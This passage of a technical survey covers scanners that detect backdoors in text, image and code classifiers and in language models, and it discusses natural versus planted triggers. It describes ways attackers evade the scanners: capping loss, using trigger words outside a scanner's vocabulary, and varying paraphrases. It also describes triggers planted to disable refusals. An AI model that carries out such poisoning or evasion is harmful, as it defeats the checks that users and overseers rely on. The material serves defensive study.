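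An attacker can also aim at the threshold directly. Shen and colleagues trained backdoors with an objective that gave no reward for lowering a triggered text's loss below a chosen floor. With a floor of 0.5 on sentiment models, the attack success rate and DBS's accuracy were both 85%. With a floor of 1, DBS's accuracy fell to 65%, but the attack worked only 53% of the time. They conclude that an attacker can hardly have both a moderate loss and a high success rate. This held in their experiments, but it isn't mathematically necessary. In a two-label task, any text with a loss below about 0.69 is classified as the target label, so a model could keep every triggered text at 0.5 and still have a success rate of 100%.

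### Searching over whole words

DBS's one-hot weightings guarantee real tokens but not real words, since a token may be only a fragment of a word. Liu and colleagues show why this is a problem using the word "immensity", which BERT splits into "im", "men" and "sity". When they searched for three tokens in a row with GBDA, an existing method that optimizes each token separately, it favoured "im", "van" and "duty". No combination of its highest-ranked candidates flipped more than 70% of the sentences, whereas "immensity" flipped them all.

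PICCOLO gives a probability to each of 7,000 common words instead of to each token. A fixed table lists each word's tokens in seven slots, enough for the longest words, and fills unused slots with a meaningless padding token. Multiplying the word probabilities by this table and then by the embedding table gives the vectors that go into the model. Every step is differentiable, so gradients reach the word probabilities. A single probability controls all three tokens of "immensity" ("im", "men" and "sity"), so they can only gain or lose weight together.

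The result is a ranking of likely words. PICCOLO takes the most likely words from two inverted positions, 20 in all for a DistilBERT model and 40 for a GPT model, and tests them singly and in pairs. If any word or pair flips more than 90% of the sentences, PICCOLO flags the model. It doesn't try to recover the exact trigger, because the trigger's length is unknown and a long search would create false positives. Liu and colleagues say that in sentiment analysis it is easy to find a sequence of words that flips every sentence, even in a clean model. DBS is fully exposed to this problem because it searches for ten tokens.

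Even this short list allows many attempts, since 20 words make 210 singles and pairs, and 40 words make 820. When PICCOLO relied on this step alone, it wrongly flagged 4 of 120 clean DistilBERT models and 12 of 120 clean GPT models. GPT's longer list may partly explain its higher rate, though the two architectures also differ in other ways.

### The word discriminativity test

Many phrase triggers fail the 90% test because no single word or pair of words from the phrase is enough. One competition model had the trigger "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief". The three words "discern belief commentator" worked as a trigger, but "commentator" ranked only 330th in the inverted list, and trying every three-word combination of the top 330 words would take too long. For such cases, PICCOLO has a second test that checks whether the classifier relies unusually heavily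 on the presence of a candidate word.

The test uses the model's summary vector, which is the final vector at the special token BERT places at the start of each text. A small classifier reads this vector to choose the label. PICCOLO collects summary vectors for a set of sentences with the candidate word $w$ inserted at random places, and for sentences without the word. It then trains a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. The linear classifier's weights, $\theta_w$, indicate which coordinates of the summary vector record that the word is present. In a preliminary experiment on ordinary BERT, such classifiers averaged more than 90% accuracy across 500 random words.

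PICCOLO next measures how much each coordinate matters to the suspected target $y$. It takes random summary vectors, moves one coordinate through the range that natural sentences produce, and records how far the gap between the target's logit and the original label's logit changes. If $\Delta(c)$ is that gap for a summary vector $c$, the importance of coordinate $i$ is

$$I_y[i]=\mathbb{E}_c\left[\max_k \Delta(c_{i\to k})-\min_k \Delta(c_{i\to k})\right],$$

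where $c_{i\to k}$ is $c$ with its $i$th coordinate set to $k$. The score for the word is the dot product $\theta_w\cdot I_y$, which tends to be large when the coordinates that record the word are also the ones on which the label depends. PICCOLO flags the model if the score exceeds 170. For the seven-word trigger above, "belief" scored 193. The most likely word in one clean model, "ignite", scored 119.

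Liu and colleagues justify the test by comparing two training sets. In poisoned data, texts with the trigger have the target label and the original texts don't. A classifier that detects one of the trigger's words learns from data labeled in almost the same way, so it and the backdoored model should rely on similar coordinates.

The argument is plausible, but it separates planted words from natural ones less cleanly than it seems to. Ordinary reviews containing "awful" are also mostly negative, so a clean sentiment classifier can also learn to rely on that word. The test works only if the planted association is stronger, and the threshold of 170 sets how much stronger it must be. Liu and colleagues chose this threshold empirically and suggest treating it as the largest score any word reaches on any clean classifier. Estimating that maximum again requires a collection of clean models.

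The score is also a rough measure. The size of $\theta_w$ depends on how the linear classifier was trained, so 170 is meaningful only under the same training procedure. Since $I_y$ is a range, it can't be negative, so it measures how strongly a coordinate affects the label but not whether raising it favours the target or the original label.

### PICCOLO's errors on clean models

Liu and colleagues evaluated PICCOLO on 3,839 models, of which 1,907 were clean and 1,932 had backdoors of 17 kinds. They report a ROC-AUC of around 0.9, compared with 0.70 for GBDA. In the main result tables, PICCOLO wrongly flagged 113 of the 1,476 clean models (7.7%) and missed 12.8% of the backdoored ones.

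PICCOLO wrongly flagged 9% of the competition's clean sentiment models and 3% of its clean models that mark names. This may be because sentiment models respond to many ordinary words and so probably have more natural triggers, but the scanner also had to look for different kinds of backdoor in the two types of model.

Liu and colleagues measured each component's contribution by removing one at a time and scanning the round 6 test set. The totals below combine DistilBERT and GPT.

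| Version of PICCOLO | Clean models flagged, of 240 | Backdoored models missed, of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 18 | 27 |
| Without the discriminativity test | 16 | 95 |
| Searching over tokens, not words | 41 | 46 |
| With a standard softmax for the word weights | 42 | 66 |

The discriminativity test finds 68 more backdoors and adds only two false positives, which is an excellent trade. But PICCOLO runs it only on models that the 90% test has not flagged, so it can flag more models but can't clear any that were wrongly flagged. If one word flips 95% of the sentences in a clean model, PICCOLO flags the model without examining its internal behaviour.

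PICCOLO's protection for clean models comes from its search. Requiring whole words cut the false positives from 41 to 18 because, as Liu and colleagues explain, some lists of tokens that form no word have a high success rate on clean models. This agrees with the result for DBS, where forcing the search onto real tokens accounted for most of the improvement. Rescaling the word weights to add up to 1 only every 30 rounds had a similar effect, since it allows several promising words to gain weight before they compete.

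One term in PICCOLO's loss directly targets natural triggers by penalizing words that cause the same error in a randomly chosen clean model for the same task. Liu and colleagues call this term optional because a defender may not have such a model, and they don't report how many false positives it prevents. The term serves the same purpose as DBS's second sentiment model. Both scanners thus depend on clean models to rule out natural triggers, and they also use known models to set their thresholds.

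Restricting the search to words also lets attackers evade detection by using words outside the search list. PICCOLO detected only 53% to 58% of the backdoored models when Liu and colleagues planted triggers made of words outside its list of 7,000. Expanding the list to 21,000 words raised the figure to between 85% and 87%, but their graphics card had too little memory for a larger list. PICCOLO also does worse on long triggers. In round 5, it found 96% of the backdoors with a single-character trigger but 68% of those with a phrase or sentence, and it missed most of the models that responded to a 31-word sentence about an "Outside Context Problem".

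### When the trigger has no fixed words

Zeng and colleagues object that a trigger based on sentence structure or style may have no fixed words for a scanner to find. This objection applies to both DBS and PICCOLO. Zeng and colleagues estimate a less than 5% chance of drawing suitable clean samples, but this is for a success rate of 0.8, and PICCOLO's own test requires more than 0.9.

Yet both scanners did well on structural triggers in their developers' experiments. DBS scored 95% on Hidden Killer, and PICCOLO was at least 90% accurate on each of six sets of 40 models with Hidden Killer and six more with Combination Lock. Liu and colleagues found that although the attacks used abstract triggers, the poisoned texts repeated certain words, and the models learned those. In a sentiment task, the phrase "when you" appeared 3 times among 6,921 clean training sentences but 120 times in the poisoned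 set, because the program that restructured the sentences kept producing the same openings. Combination Lock's synonyms produced similar repetition.

These successes therefore answer the objection only when the attacker's paraphrases are repetitive. An attacker who used a larger language model to vary the wording could teach the same structure with fewer repeated phrases, leaving little for either scanner to find.

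PICCOLO's accuracy also depends on the classifier's task. Its worse-than-chance result in Zeng and colleagues' tests came from toxic-comment classifiers. A milder version of this result appears in Liu and colleagues' own experiments with Hidden Killer and Combination Lock, where PICCOLO wrongly flagged 11 of 80 clean models trained to recognise offensive posts, but only 9 of 160 trained on film reviews or news topics. A single insult can make a post offensive, so even a clean classifier for this task may learn to let one word outweigh the rest of the text.

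A defender could try to overcome the sampling problem by repeating the scan with different clean sentences. If each draw independently had a 5% chance of being suitable, the defender would need 14 scans for an even chance of at least one suitable draw. Each extra scan would also increase the chance of finding a word that passes the 90% test on a clean model.

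## Natural backdoors found in normally trained models

PICCOLO's developers counted a working trigger found in a clean model as an error. Several of them later took part in a study that treated such triggers as findings in their own right. In that study, Tao and colleagues searched 56 clean models and reported at least one natural backdoor in every one.

The models were 40 image classifiers, 14 text classifiers and two models that analyse compiled programs, all from public repositories. Tao and colleagues used 20 kinds of planted backdoor from earlier research as templates, 11 for images and nine for text. They looked for natural triggers of similar forms, such as a small patch on a picture or a word inserted into a sentence.

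### Text classifiers and the word "tomatoes"

The text classifiers judged film reviews or sorted news articles into four topics. Tao and colleagues ran PICCOLO and DBS on them with 40 or 80 sample texts, then measured how often the resulting triggers worked on the whole test set. For all 14 models, they report triggers of at most ten words that worked more than 80% of the time. On one set of film reviews, four words fooled three classifiers more than 94% of the time.

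In the most striking example, adding the single word "tomatoes" flipped the model's classification of 90% of the test reviews. The printed sample is a glowing review that the model classifies as negative once the word is added. The two planted triggers shown for comparison, from IARPA's competition, are six and eight words long.

"Tomatoes" is a real word that expresses no opinion of a film, so neither a search restricted to real words nor a filter for sentiment words would rule it out.

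These results probably understate what an embedding-space search would find in the same models, because that search has a wider choice of vectors. Tao and colleagues report no search for natural triggers based on sentence structure or style, so their text results don't show whether clean models have natural counterparts to those dynamic triggers.

### Image classifiers and the size of a trigger

Tao and colleagues found a natural patch that made a clean VGG16 image classifier give 93.82% of 50,000 test images the same label. The patch is a square of about 22 by 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the image. The planted patch they compare it with, in a poisoned model, is about 48 by 48 pixels, or 4.6% of the image.

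A small trigger therefore shows that a model is easy to manipulate, but it doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor. The same is true of text triggers if size means word count, as "tomatoes" shows.

Tao and colleagues' search found 315 natural backdoors across the image models. Among three existing scanners, Neural Cleanse found 24, ABS found 53 and DualTanh found 65. The gap partly reflects scope, because those scanners found only patches, while the new search also covered blended images, colour filters and other changes to the whole picture. PICCOLO and DBS supplied the text triggers and are not part of this comparison.

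The total also depends on what counts as a valid trigger. Tao and colleagues accepted any natural trigger no larger than the planted one it was modelled on. One planted attack combines halves of two pictures, so they allowed the natural version to replace half of every image. It succeeded 99.95% of the time on average in 20 classifiers of small images, a result they call unsurprising. Natural versions of an attack that slightly warps the image succeeded only 31.5% of the time. The patches, which succeeded 88% of the time, are better evidence of a hidden weakness than the half-images.

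### A definition that leaves out origin

Tao and colleagues define a backdoor by what it does. Let $f$ be the model, $g$ a fixed way of transforming an input, $y_t$ the target and $f^{(h)}$ an imaginary function that classifies inputs as a person would. The model has a backdoor if a single $g$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell(f(x),y)\le\eta,\qquad \mathbb{E}\,\ell(f(g(x)),y_t)\le\tau,\qquad \mathbb{E}\,\ell(f^{(h)}(g(x)),f^{(h)}(x))\le\gamma,$$

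where $\eta$, $\tau$ and $\gamma$ are small. The first condition requires the model to be accurate on ordinary inputs. The second requires the same transformation to push most inputs of the victim class to the target. The third requires a person to classify the transformed input as before, though the person may well notice the change. Nothing in the definition refers to how the model came to respond this way, so it covers planted and natural backdoors alike.

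No one can compute $f^{(h)}$, so Tao and colleagues replace the third condition with a limit on some measurable distance, such as the number of changed pixels or added words. This substitute works poorly for text. In their second natural example, adding "compelling refreshing refreshing" flips a negative review to positive. The trigger is only three words long, but those words are praise, so a classifier is partly right to give them weight. A limit on word count doesn't distinguish them from "tomatoes".

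The definition resembles that of a universal adversarial perturbation, such as the faint pattern that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues added to photographs. Tao and colleagues distinguish the two by form. A universal adversarial perturbation has to be nearly invisible, changes the input directly and need not lead to any particular label. A natural backdoor has a target label, may be plainly visible and can involve a more complicated change, such as a colour filter. A faint pattern that sends every photograph to one chosen label fits both definitions.

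In their 2026 study of code models, Chen and colleagues distinguish universal adversarial perturbations from natural backdoors by their cause. In their account, a universal adversarial perturbation exploits the model's sensitivity and need not resemble anything in the training data, while a natural backdoor relies on a real feature of the data, such as a variable name, that the model has learned to use as a shortcut. This distinction is more useful in principle, but it is hard to apply to a trigger produced by an optimizer. For example, one of their own triggers is the variable name "Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice", but "Choice" doesn't occur anywhere in the dataset for that task.

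On either account, an embedding vector that matches no word is a natural universal perturbation but not yet a natural backdoor, because no one can type it and there is no text for a person to classify.

### Evidence on causes

Shared geometry explains how one change can affect many inputs, but not where the directions come from. Tao and colleagues attribute them mainly to the dataset. They built triggers that worked on three image classifiers at once, then tried them on other classifiers trained on the same ten-label dataset, CIFAR-10. Most succeeded more than 70% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. Triggers built from one family of network designs usually worked less well on other families. Retraining a model with different settings weakened the triggers somewhat, and smaller training batches lowered their success rate by about 20 percentage points.

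This evidence is indirect because Tao and colleagues never varied the dataset. They varied the design and the training settings, and inferred the dataset's importance from how well the triggers survived those changes. They ran these tests only on images.

Chen and colleagues examined the training data more directly, measuring how often each token occurs alongside the target and flagging tokens more than three standard deviations above the average. Every trigger they list contains at least one flagged token. A trigger for code search lost much of its effect when they removed "filename", while removing unflagged tokens generally made little difference. But the five most strongly associated tokens worked only slightly better as triggers than five random ones, so the search must also have found combinations that the association scores don't explain.

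The listed triggers also contain the words they target. One that makes a model describe a function as closing something contains "close" twice, and one for the target "read" contains that word three times. The two search triggers, for queries mentioning "file" and "data", contain "filename" and "data". A model that treats a variable called "close" as a hint about closing has learned something sensible about how programmers choose names, so these triggers are more like a meaningful cue, such as "awful" in a film review, than an incidental one, such as "tomatoes".

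### Natural backdoors in code models

Chen and colleagues tested six models. They fine-tuned three small ones, CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder, for four tasks: detecting defects, finding code that matches a query, summarising code and repairing it. They used two larger models, StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder, without fine-tuning and only to summarise code. They could see only the outputs of the sixth, GPT-3.5, so they trained a small model to imitate it and searched that model for backdoors instead.

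The main experiment covered 44 scenarios, with 12 targets for each fine-tuned model and four for each of the two larger models. In each scenario, a scanner called EliBadCode searched for a new variable or function name that would make the model produce the target. Chen and colleagues measured the attack success rate in 38 of the scenarios.

| Task | Scenarios | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
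| Detecting defects | 6 | 2.8% to 73.8% |
| Summarising code, fine-tuned models | 12 | 1.0% to 22.4% |
| Summarising code, larger models | 8 | 2.6% to 10.4% |
| Repairing code | 12 | 1.2% to 9.1% |

The other six scenarios concern code search, where the triggers moved the altered code to an average position 24% to 32% of the way down the results. After a repair that targeted these triggers, the average position was 47% to 50%.

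Chen and colleagues' figures support a weaker claim than their conclusion that natural backdoors are prevalent in code models. None of the 38 success rates reaches the 80% that Tao and colleagues report for text classifiers, and a trigger that works 1% of the time is hardly a backdoor in the latter's sense. The highest rates come from three defect detectors with only 60% to 66% accuracy, and such classifiers probably have many inputs close to the decision boundary. Planted triggers in the same detectors succeeded almost every time.

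Individual failures can still be serious. When the name "id" was changed to "jupyter_eid", StarCoder summarized a function that closes an item as one that opens a project. A trigger found in the imitation of GPT-3.5 also worked on GPT-3.5 itself 12% of the time, though two others failed to transfer.

In the last of CodeBERT's 12 layers, a planted trigger also moved the internal representation farther than a natural one, by an average distance of 7.82 compared with 2.82. Inputs with the planted trigger formed a separate cluster, while those with the natural trigger stayed mixed with ordinary code. This suggests a way to tell the two apart, but the comparison is not a fair test of origin, because the planted trigger nearly always changed the label and the natural ones in CodeBERT did so much less often. A trigger that changes the label less often should move the representation less, whatever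 its origin.

How an attacker plants a backdoor may also affect whether it can be detected. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) analyses language models whose developers planted harmless triggers during pre-training. It warns that if such backdoors use the model's normal circuits, detectors that look for abnormal internal activity will miss them.

### The dispute over origin

Tao and colleagues compare backdoors to security holes in software. Programmers plant some holes deliberately but create most by mistake, and an attacker can use either kind. On this view, a scanner that finds "tomatoes" has succeeded, and the owner should repair the model however the backdoor got there.

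In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) call the line between a trigger and a natural feature "largely artificial" unless the defender makes extra assumptions. They planted a backdoor by pasting hats onto correctly labelled training pictures of cats. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the model towards "cat". A model could learn the same rule from an unpoisoned dataset in which many cats happened to wear hats. Natural features can also act as triggers. Adding a tennis ball to a picture makes a classifier trained on unpoisoned data predict "tennis ball".

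Some assumption is unavoidable, so Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the planted trigger is the strongest feature in the training set, meaning the one for which each additional example changes the model's output most. They argue that a stronger natural feature would make a better trigger, and there would be no reason for a defence to single out the planted one.

That reasoning works for a defender who only wants to prevent manipulation, but not for one who wants to know whether a supplier cheated. Whether a trigger is evidence of cheating depends on whether it was planted, regardless of its strength. The method also needs the training data, which the buyer of a finished model usually doesn't have.

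The opposing argument is that the distinction between planted and natural backdoors affects how people should respond when they find one. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) note in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that a provider may face consequences if someone detects its tampering. Such consequences would make no sense for natural backdoors, which Tao and colleagues found in all 56 models, because a provider whose classifier reacts to "tomatoes" may have used a poor dataset but hasn't attacked its customers.

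The value of an alarm also depends on whether the trigger was planted or arose naturally. Suppose that one model in 100 has a planted backdoor. If all models have a trigger of some kind and a scanner flags every one, an alarm leaves the chance of tampering at 1%. In its main results, PICCOLO caught 87% of backdoored models and flagged 7.7% of clean ones. At those rates, an alarm would raise the chance to about 10%, which is high enough to justify a closer look but far too low to support an accusation.

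Natural and planted backdoors may also differ in who can exploit them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) argues that anyone can potentially exploit a natural adversarial example, whereas its planted backdoors work only for people with a secret key. This distinction doesn't apply to a planted phrase, which works for anyone who learns it. Even a secret key doesn't guarantee its holder an advantage. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that, in one of the 2022 paper's constructions, people without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key holder can.

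Bogdanov and colleagues also prove that, for some networks, no test of the weights can tell whether a backdoor was planted much better than guessing would, however much computing power it uses. In their construction, the attacker changes only how the network's first layer gets its random numbers, and the resulting weights are statistically close to those of an honestly trained model. But the proof doesn't show that poisoned language models are undetectable, because it covers only networks with a fixed random first layer and other restrictions, and the backdoor makes very different inputs give nearly the same output instead of forcing a chosen target.

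An owner choosing a remedy has a practical reason to ask where a trigger came from, even though repair looks like the strongest ground for ignoring origin. Fine-pruning, a standard remedy for planted backdoors, removes neurons that clean inputs rarely activate. In Tao and colleagues' experiments, it hardly affected natural patches, which rely on neurons the model needs for ordinary work. Retraining one classifier against natural patches worked better, cutting their success rate from 95% to 27% while lowering accuracy from 93.1% to 91.0%, but the half-image triggers still worked every time. Chen and colleagues found that only one of five defences consistently reduced the effect of natural triggers, and it protects only against triggers that the scanner has already found.

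### Which behaviour counts as harmful

Any fixed change that forces a classifier to give the wrong label is a fault, but a chat model is supposed to change its behaviour when certain words appear. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues give the example of "Respond Spanish:", which makes a model answer almost any text in Spanish. This works much like a backdoor, and models contain a practically endless number of such rules. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a defender must know which behaviour the attacker wants, such as answering harmful requests, because a general search for triggers would mostly find harmless ones.

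Chen and colleagues face a similar problem with code. A defect detector should pay attention to "strcpy", a function that often causes memory errors, so they call a feature a natural backdoor only when the model relies on it far more than the rest of the evidence justifies, rather than whenever it predicts the label well. They concede that the boundary isn't always clear.

Specifying the harmful behaviour to search for rules out "Respond Spanish:", but a defender looking for harmful answers could then miss a backdoor that inserts advertisements. Many natural triggers also remain, because they produce the specified behaviour too. Hughes and colleagues tested this on language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters in which they had planted triggers that switch off refusals. When they tried some 12,000 vocabulary tokens one at a time, the planted trigger usually had a high success rate, but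 so did many other tokens. Poisoning seems to have made the models easier to manipulate in general, so some of these other tokens may be side effects of the attack rather than natural triggers.

A gradient-based search for text that stops the model refusing found generic jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, but never the planted trigger. When Hughes and colleagues also measured how sharply each token disrupted the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusal, they recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

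## EX-RAY, T-Miner and CSO-LLM: how unusual is the internal direction

Limits on size and vocabulary don't exclude natural triggers like "tomatoes", so some scanners examine what a candidate trigger does inside the model. They assume that a natural trigger usually imitates the target class, while a planted one relies on a mechanism that exists only because of the attacker's training.

*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of such imitation. A patch of 25 by 25 pixels made a clean image classifier label 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos, another kind of bird. The patch looked like a junco's eye and beak. A purple polygon planted as a trigger would not resemble its target class.

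### Splitting a perturbation into two parts

An invented example shows how a scanner could measure this. Suppose a film-review classifier has a hidden state with three coordinates, and the average positive review differs from the average negative one by $d=(3,4,0)$. This vector has length 5, so the natural class difference has direction $u=d/5=(0.6,\,0.8,\,0)$. Suppose also that changing the hidden state by $\delta$ raises the "positive" label by $w\cdot\delta$ logits, with $w=(1,1,2)$, and that a typical negative review flips to positive after a rise of 5 logits.

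Any change splits into a part along the class difference and a remainder at right angles to it:

$$\delta=(\delta\cdot u)\,u+r.$$

| | Trigger that resembles praise | Trigger that resembles a code word |
|---|---|---|
| Change $\delta$ | (3, 3, 0.5) | (1, 0, 3) |
| Part along the class difference | (2.52, 3.36, 0) | (0.36, 0.48, 0) |
| Remainder $r$ | (0.48, −0.36, 0.5) | (0.64, −0.48, 3) |
| Logits from the class part | 5.88 | 0.84 |
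| Logits from the remainder | 1.12 | 6.16 |
| Share of the effect due to the class part | 84% | 12% |

Both triggers add 7 logits and flip the review, so their success rates would look the same. Without the class part, the first adds only 1.12 logits and fails, while the second adds 6.16 and still works. A scanner that removed the class part would keep only the second trigger.

Under the strict form of the hypothesis, planted features are orthogonal to benign ones (at right angles to them), so removing the class part does not weaken a planted trigger. Some rule of this kind is especially important for scanners that put few limits on the trigger's form. Li and colleagues describe FeatureRE, a 2022 scanner for image models, as one of several that train a network to reproduce whatever change the attacker makes to an input. A network with that much freedom could redraw a cat as a dog, and the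 scanner would need a criterion for rejecting the result.

### Exchanging neurons between two classes

EX-RAY takes a trigger that another scanner has found in an image classifier and classifies it as natural or planted. It works with feature maps, the grids of numbers in which a layer records where each visual feature appears. Let $g$ be the network up to a chosen layer and $h$ the rest. For a picture $x_v$ of the victim class $V$ and a picture $x_t$ of the target class $T$, EX-RAY looks for the smallest mask $M$, with one value between 0 and 1 for each feature map, such that

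$$h\big(M\odot g(x_t)+(1-M)\odot g(x_v)\big)=T,$$
$$h\big(M\odot g(x_v)+(1-M)\odot g(x_t)\big)=V.$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies each feature map by its own mask value. The two conditions require that swapping the selected feature maps between the two pictures also swaps their labels. The search starts by swapping every map, which always swaps the labels, and then reduces the mask while both conditions hold. It fits one mask to many random pairs, so the result describes the two classes rather than two particular pictures.

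Liu and colleagues call this symmetric feature differencing. The symmetry matters because a trigger can work by hiding the victim's features as well as by adding the target's, and copying in one direction reveals only one of these effects. In one clean model, the one-way masks for the class difference and for a natural trigger shared only one entry, while the two-way masks overlapped heavily.

EX-RAY computes two masks. $M_1$ separates victim pictures from target pictures, and $M_2$ separates victim pictures from the same pictures with the trigger added. The trigger counts as natural if

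$$\sum_i\min(M_{1,i},M_{2,i})>\beta\,\min\Big(\sum_i M_{1,i},\ \sum_i M_{2,i}\Big),$$

with $\beta=0.8$. If the masks were $(1,\,0.5,\,0,\,1)$ and $(1,\,1,\,0,\,0)$, the overlap would be 1.5 and the smaller mask would add up to 2, so the overlap of 75% would fall just short. Two searches on a few pictures can settle on different masks that do the same job, so EX-RAY also tries each mask in the other's place. If both still exchange the labels of more than 80% of the pictures, it classifies the trigger as natural anyway.

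### What EX-RAY added to three scanners

Trigger size did not separate backdoored models from clean ones in round 2 of the TrojAI competition. The planted polygons covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. ABS uses the behaviour of internal neurons to guess likely targets and looks for a patch that flips the model's label for every sample picture. When Liu and colleagues let it search for triggers of up to 3,200 pixels, it flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models as backdoored. In clean model #123, it found a patch resembling the small symbol that distinguished two otherwise identical blue road signs.

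Liu and colleagues ran EX-RAY on triggers from ABS, Neural Cleanse (which looks for a label with an unusually small trigger), and a scanner built by the research institute SRI. They tested SRI's trigger search alone and the full scanner, which includes a classifier trained on 800 models. The table gives the results for models with polygon triggers, before and after adding EX-RAY.

| Scanner | Clean models flagged | Backdoored models found | Accuracy |
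|---|---|---|---|
| ABS, round 2 | 218 → 19 of 552 | 254 → 198 of 276 | 71% → 88% |
| ABS, round 4 | 355 → 53 of 504 | 137 → 105 of 143 | 44% → 86% |
| Neural Cleanse, round 2 | 332 → 73 of 552 | 180 → 127 of 276 | 48% → 73% |
| SRI's trigger search, round 2 | 272 → 97 of 552 | 164 → 112 of 276 | 54% → 68% |
| SRI's full scanner, round 2 | 17 → 9 of 158 | 120 → 119 of 146 | 86% → 88% |

For Neural Cleanse and SRI's trigger search, the paper prints a total of 252 backdoored models, but its accuracy figures fit 276.

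The accuracy gains partly reflect the large number of clean models. In the round 2 set, labeling every model clean would give 67% accuracy. Neural Cleanse and SRI's trigger search are only slightly more accurate than this, even with EX-RAY. ABS's accuracy in round 2 rose from 71% to 88%, but if half of the models had been backdoored, it would have risen from about 76% to 84%.

EX-RAY also clears some models that do have backdoors, including 56 of the 254 that ABS had found in round 2. It can clear a flagged model but can't flag a new one, the opposite of PICCOLO's discriminativity test. It therefore suits a scanner that finds nearly all backdoors but raises many false alarms. SRI's full scanner gained little from EX-RAY because it had few false alarms to remove.

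Simpler comparisons of internal activity were less reliable. The average distance between a triggered picture's activations and those of the target class was 0.74 for the natural trigger in model #123 and 0.59 for a planted trigger in another model, although one would expect the natural trigger to bring them closer. Distance counts every neuron, including many that don't influence the choice between the two classes.

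The choice of layer has much the same effect as the choice of threshold. On the round 2 polygons, EX-RAY at the last convolutional layer kept 141 of the 276 backdoored models and left only 6 false alarms. In the middle of the network, it kept 215 but left 54 false alarms. The second-last layer gave the best overall accuracy, keeping 198 backdoored models and leaving 19 false alarms. These settings, tuned on the training sets, transferred to new models from the same competition. On the hidden test sets for rounds 2 to 4, adding EX-RAY raised ABS's ROC-AUC from 0.74, 0.82 and 0.55 to about 0.90 in each round.

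### T-Miner's search for outliers

*T-Miner* (Azizi, Tahmid and colleagues, 2021) applied a related idea to text classifiers. It checks whether a trigger's internal representation is isolated from those of ordinary phrases that the model gives the same label, rather than comparing the trigger with the difference between two classes.

The candidates come from a second neural network, which rewrites texts of one class so that the suspect model assigns them to another. T-Miner needs no real texts because it trains this generator on random sequences of words, labelled by the suspect model. The training loss has three parts:

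$$L=\lambda_R L_R+\lambda_C L_C+\lambda_{div}L_{div}.$$

In the loss for T-Miner's generator, $L_R$ keeps most of the original words and $L_C$ rewards a change to the target label. $L_{div}$ measures how varied the added words are across a batch of texts, so reducing it pushes the generator towards a few words that work on any text. Without $L_{div}$, T-Miner missed 16 of 50 backdoored models.

After training the generator, T-Miner gives it 1,000 nonsense texts and collects the words it adds. In one film-review model, the added words included "screenplay" and "accurate", and "screenplay" was part of the trigger. T-Miner also substitutes the generator's next most probable words to create more candidates. It keeps the candidates that flip at least 60% of a separate set of nonsense texts.

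Azizi and colleagues expect this search to succeed on clean models too, because they regard universal adversarial perturbations as an inherent weakness of most text classifiers, separate from planted backdoors. They therefore require a second condition. T-Miner generates 1,000 random phrases that the suspect model already assigns to the target and records the model's last-hidden-layer activations for these phrases and for the candidates. It reduces the dimension of these vectors and runs DBSCAN, which groups points in dense regions and marks isolated ones as outliers. T-Miner flags the model if any candidate is an outlier.

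In the main experiment, T-Miner found all 240 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 3 of 240 clean ones. In most clean models, the universal perturbations clustered with the random phrases or formed their own cluster. All three errors came from the 40 clean models trained on restaurant reviews, where the outliers were phrases such as "delicious gem phenomenal". "Delicious" appeared in 20% of the positive training reviews, and Azizi and colleagues suggest treating such words as triggers inherent in the dataset.

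Azizi and colleagues separately report that T-Miner flagged 16 of 40 clean spam filters, which were of a kind known to fail under random changes to the text. They call this an "unexpected side-benefit" because it reveals fragile models, but for a buyer who wants to know about tampering, it is a 40% false-positive rate. Including the spam filters raises the overall false-positive rate from 1.3% to 6.8%.

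Another experiment casts doubt on the explanation for T-Miner's successes. Azizi and colleagues planted triggers made of very common words in 150 models, and T-Miner correctly flagged 125 of the models as backdoored. But in 63 of those 125, it recovered none of the trigger's words and flagged the model because other universal perturbations were outliers. In those 63 models, being an outlier did not distinguish the planted trigger from natural perturbations.

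The experiments also covered a narrow range of models and triggers. The classifiers were mostly recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time, plus a small transformer. The triggers in the main experiment were fixed phrases of at most four words.

### How far planted triggers stand apart

*Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared BERT's output vectors for texts with and without a trigger, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. Adding the trigger to a text left the vector's direction nearly unchanged in a clean BERT, with a similarity of 0.97, but in a backdoored BERT the similarity was 0.08, equivalent to an angle of about 85 degrees.

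This is close to literal orthogonality, but the attack produces it almost by design. In such attacks, the attacker chooses output vectors in advance and trains the model to give them whenever a trigger appears. The clean BERT is also an easy comparison, because the trigger has no special effect on it. A fairer test would compare the planted trigger with the best vector an inversion search finds in the clean model.

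Zhao and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning changes a model's internal representations, so a record of what a backdoor looks like beforehand may not match the model afterwards. This is a problem for any scanner that stores such a record, but T-Miner avoids it by generating new comparison phrases for each model. Fine-tuning could still make a planted trigger less isolated.

### CSO-LLM and the penalty on class directions

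Li and colleagues make the comparison with class features part of the search itself. Their method, class subspace orthogonalization (CSO), began with image classifiers, and CSO-LLM adapts it to language models that choose among fixed labels.

They needed it because ranking triggers by the model's confidence fails for phrases as well as for single tokens. In their backdoored film-review model, "Tell me seriously" ranked only 1,892nd among three-token triggers, with an average margin of 0.988 in favour of "positive". The best three-token trigger in the clean model, "infectious thoroughly incontournable", reached 0.997.

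For a candidate trigger $z$ and suspected target $t$, CSO-LLM computes two averages:

$$M_t(z)=\operatorname{mean}_{x}\big[p(s\mid x,z)-p(t\mid x,z)\big],$$
$$C_t(z)=\operatorname{mean}_{x,x'}\cos\big(\phi(x,z)-\phi(x),\ \phi(x')-\phi(x)\big).$$

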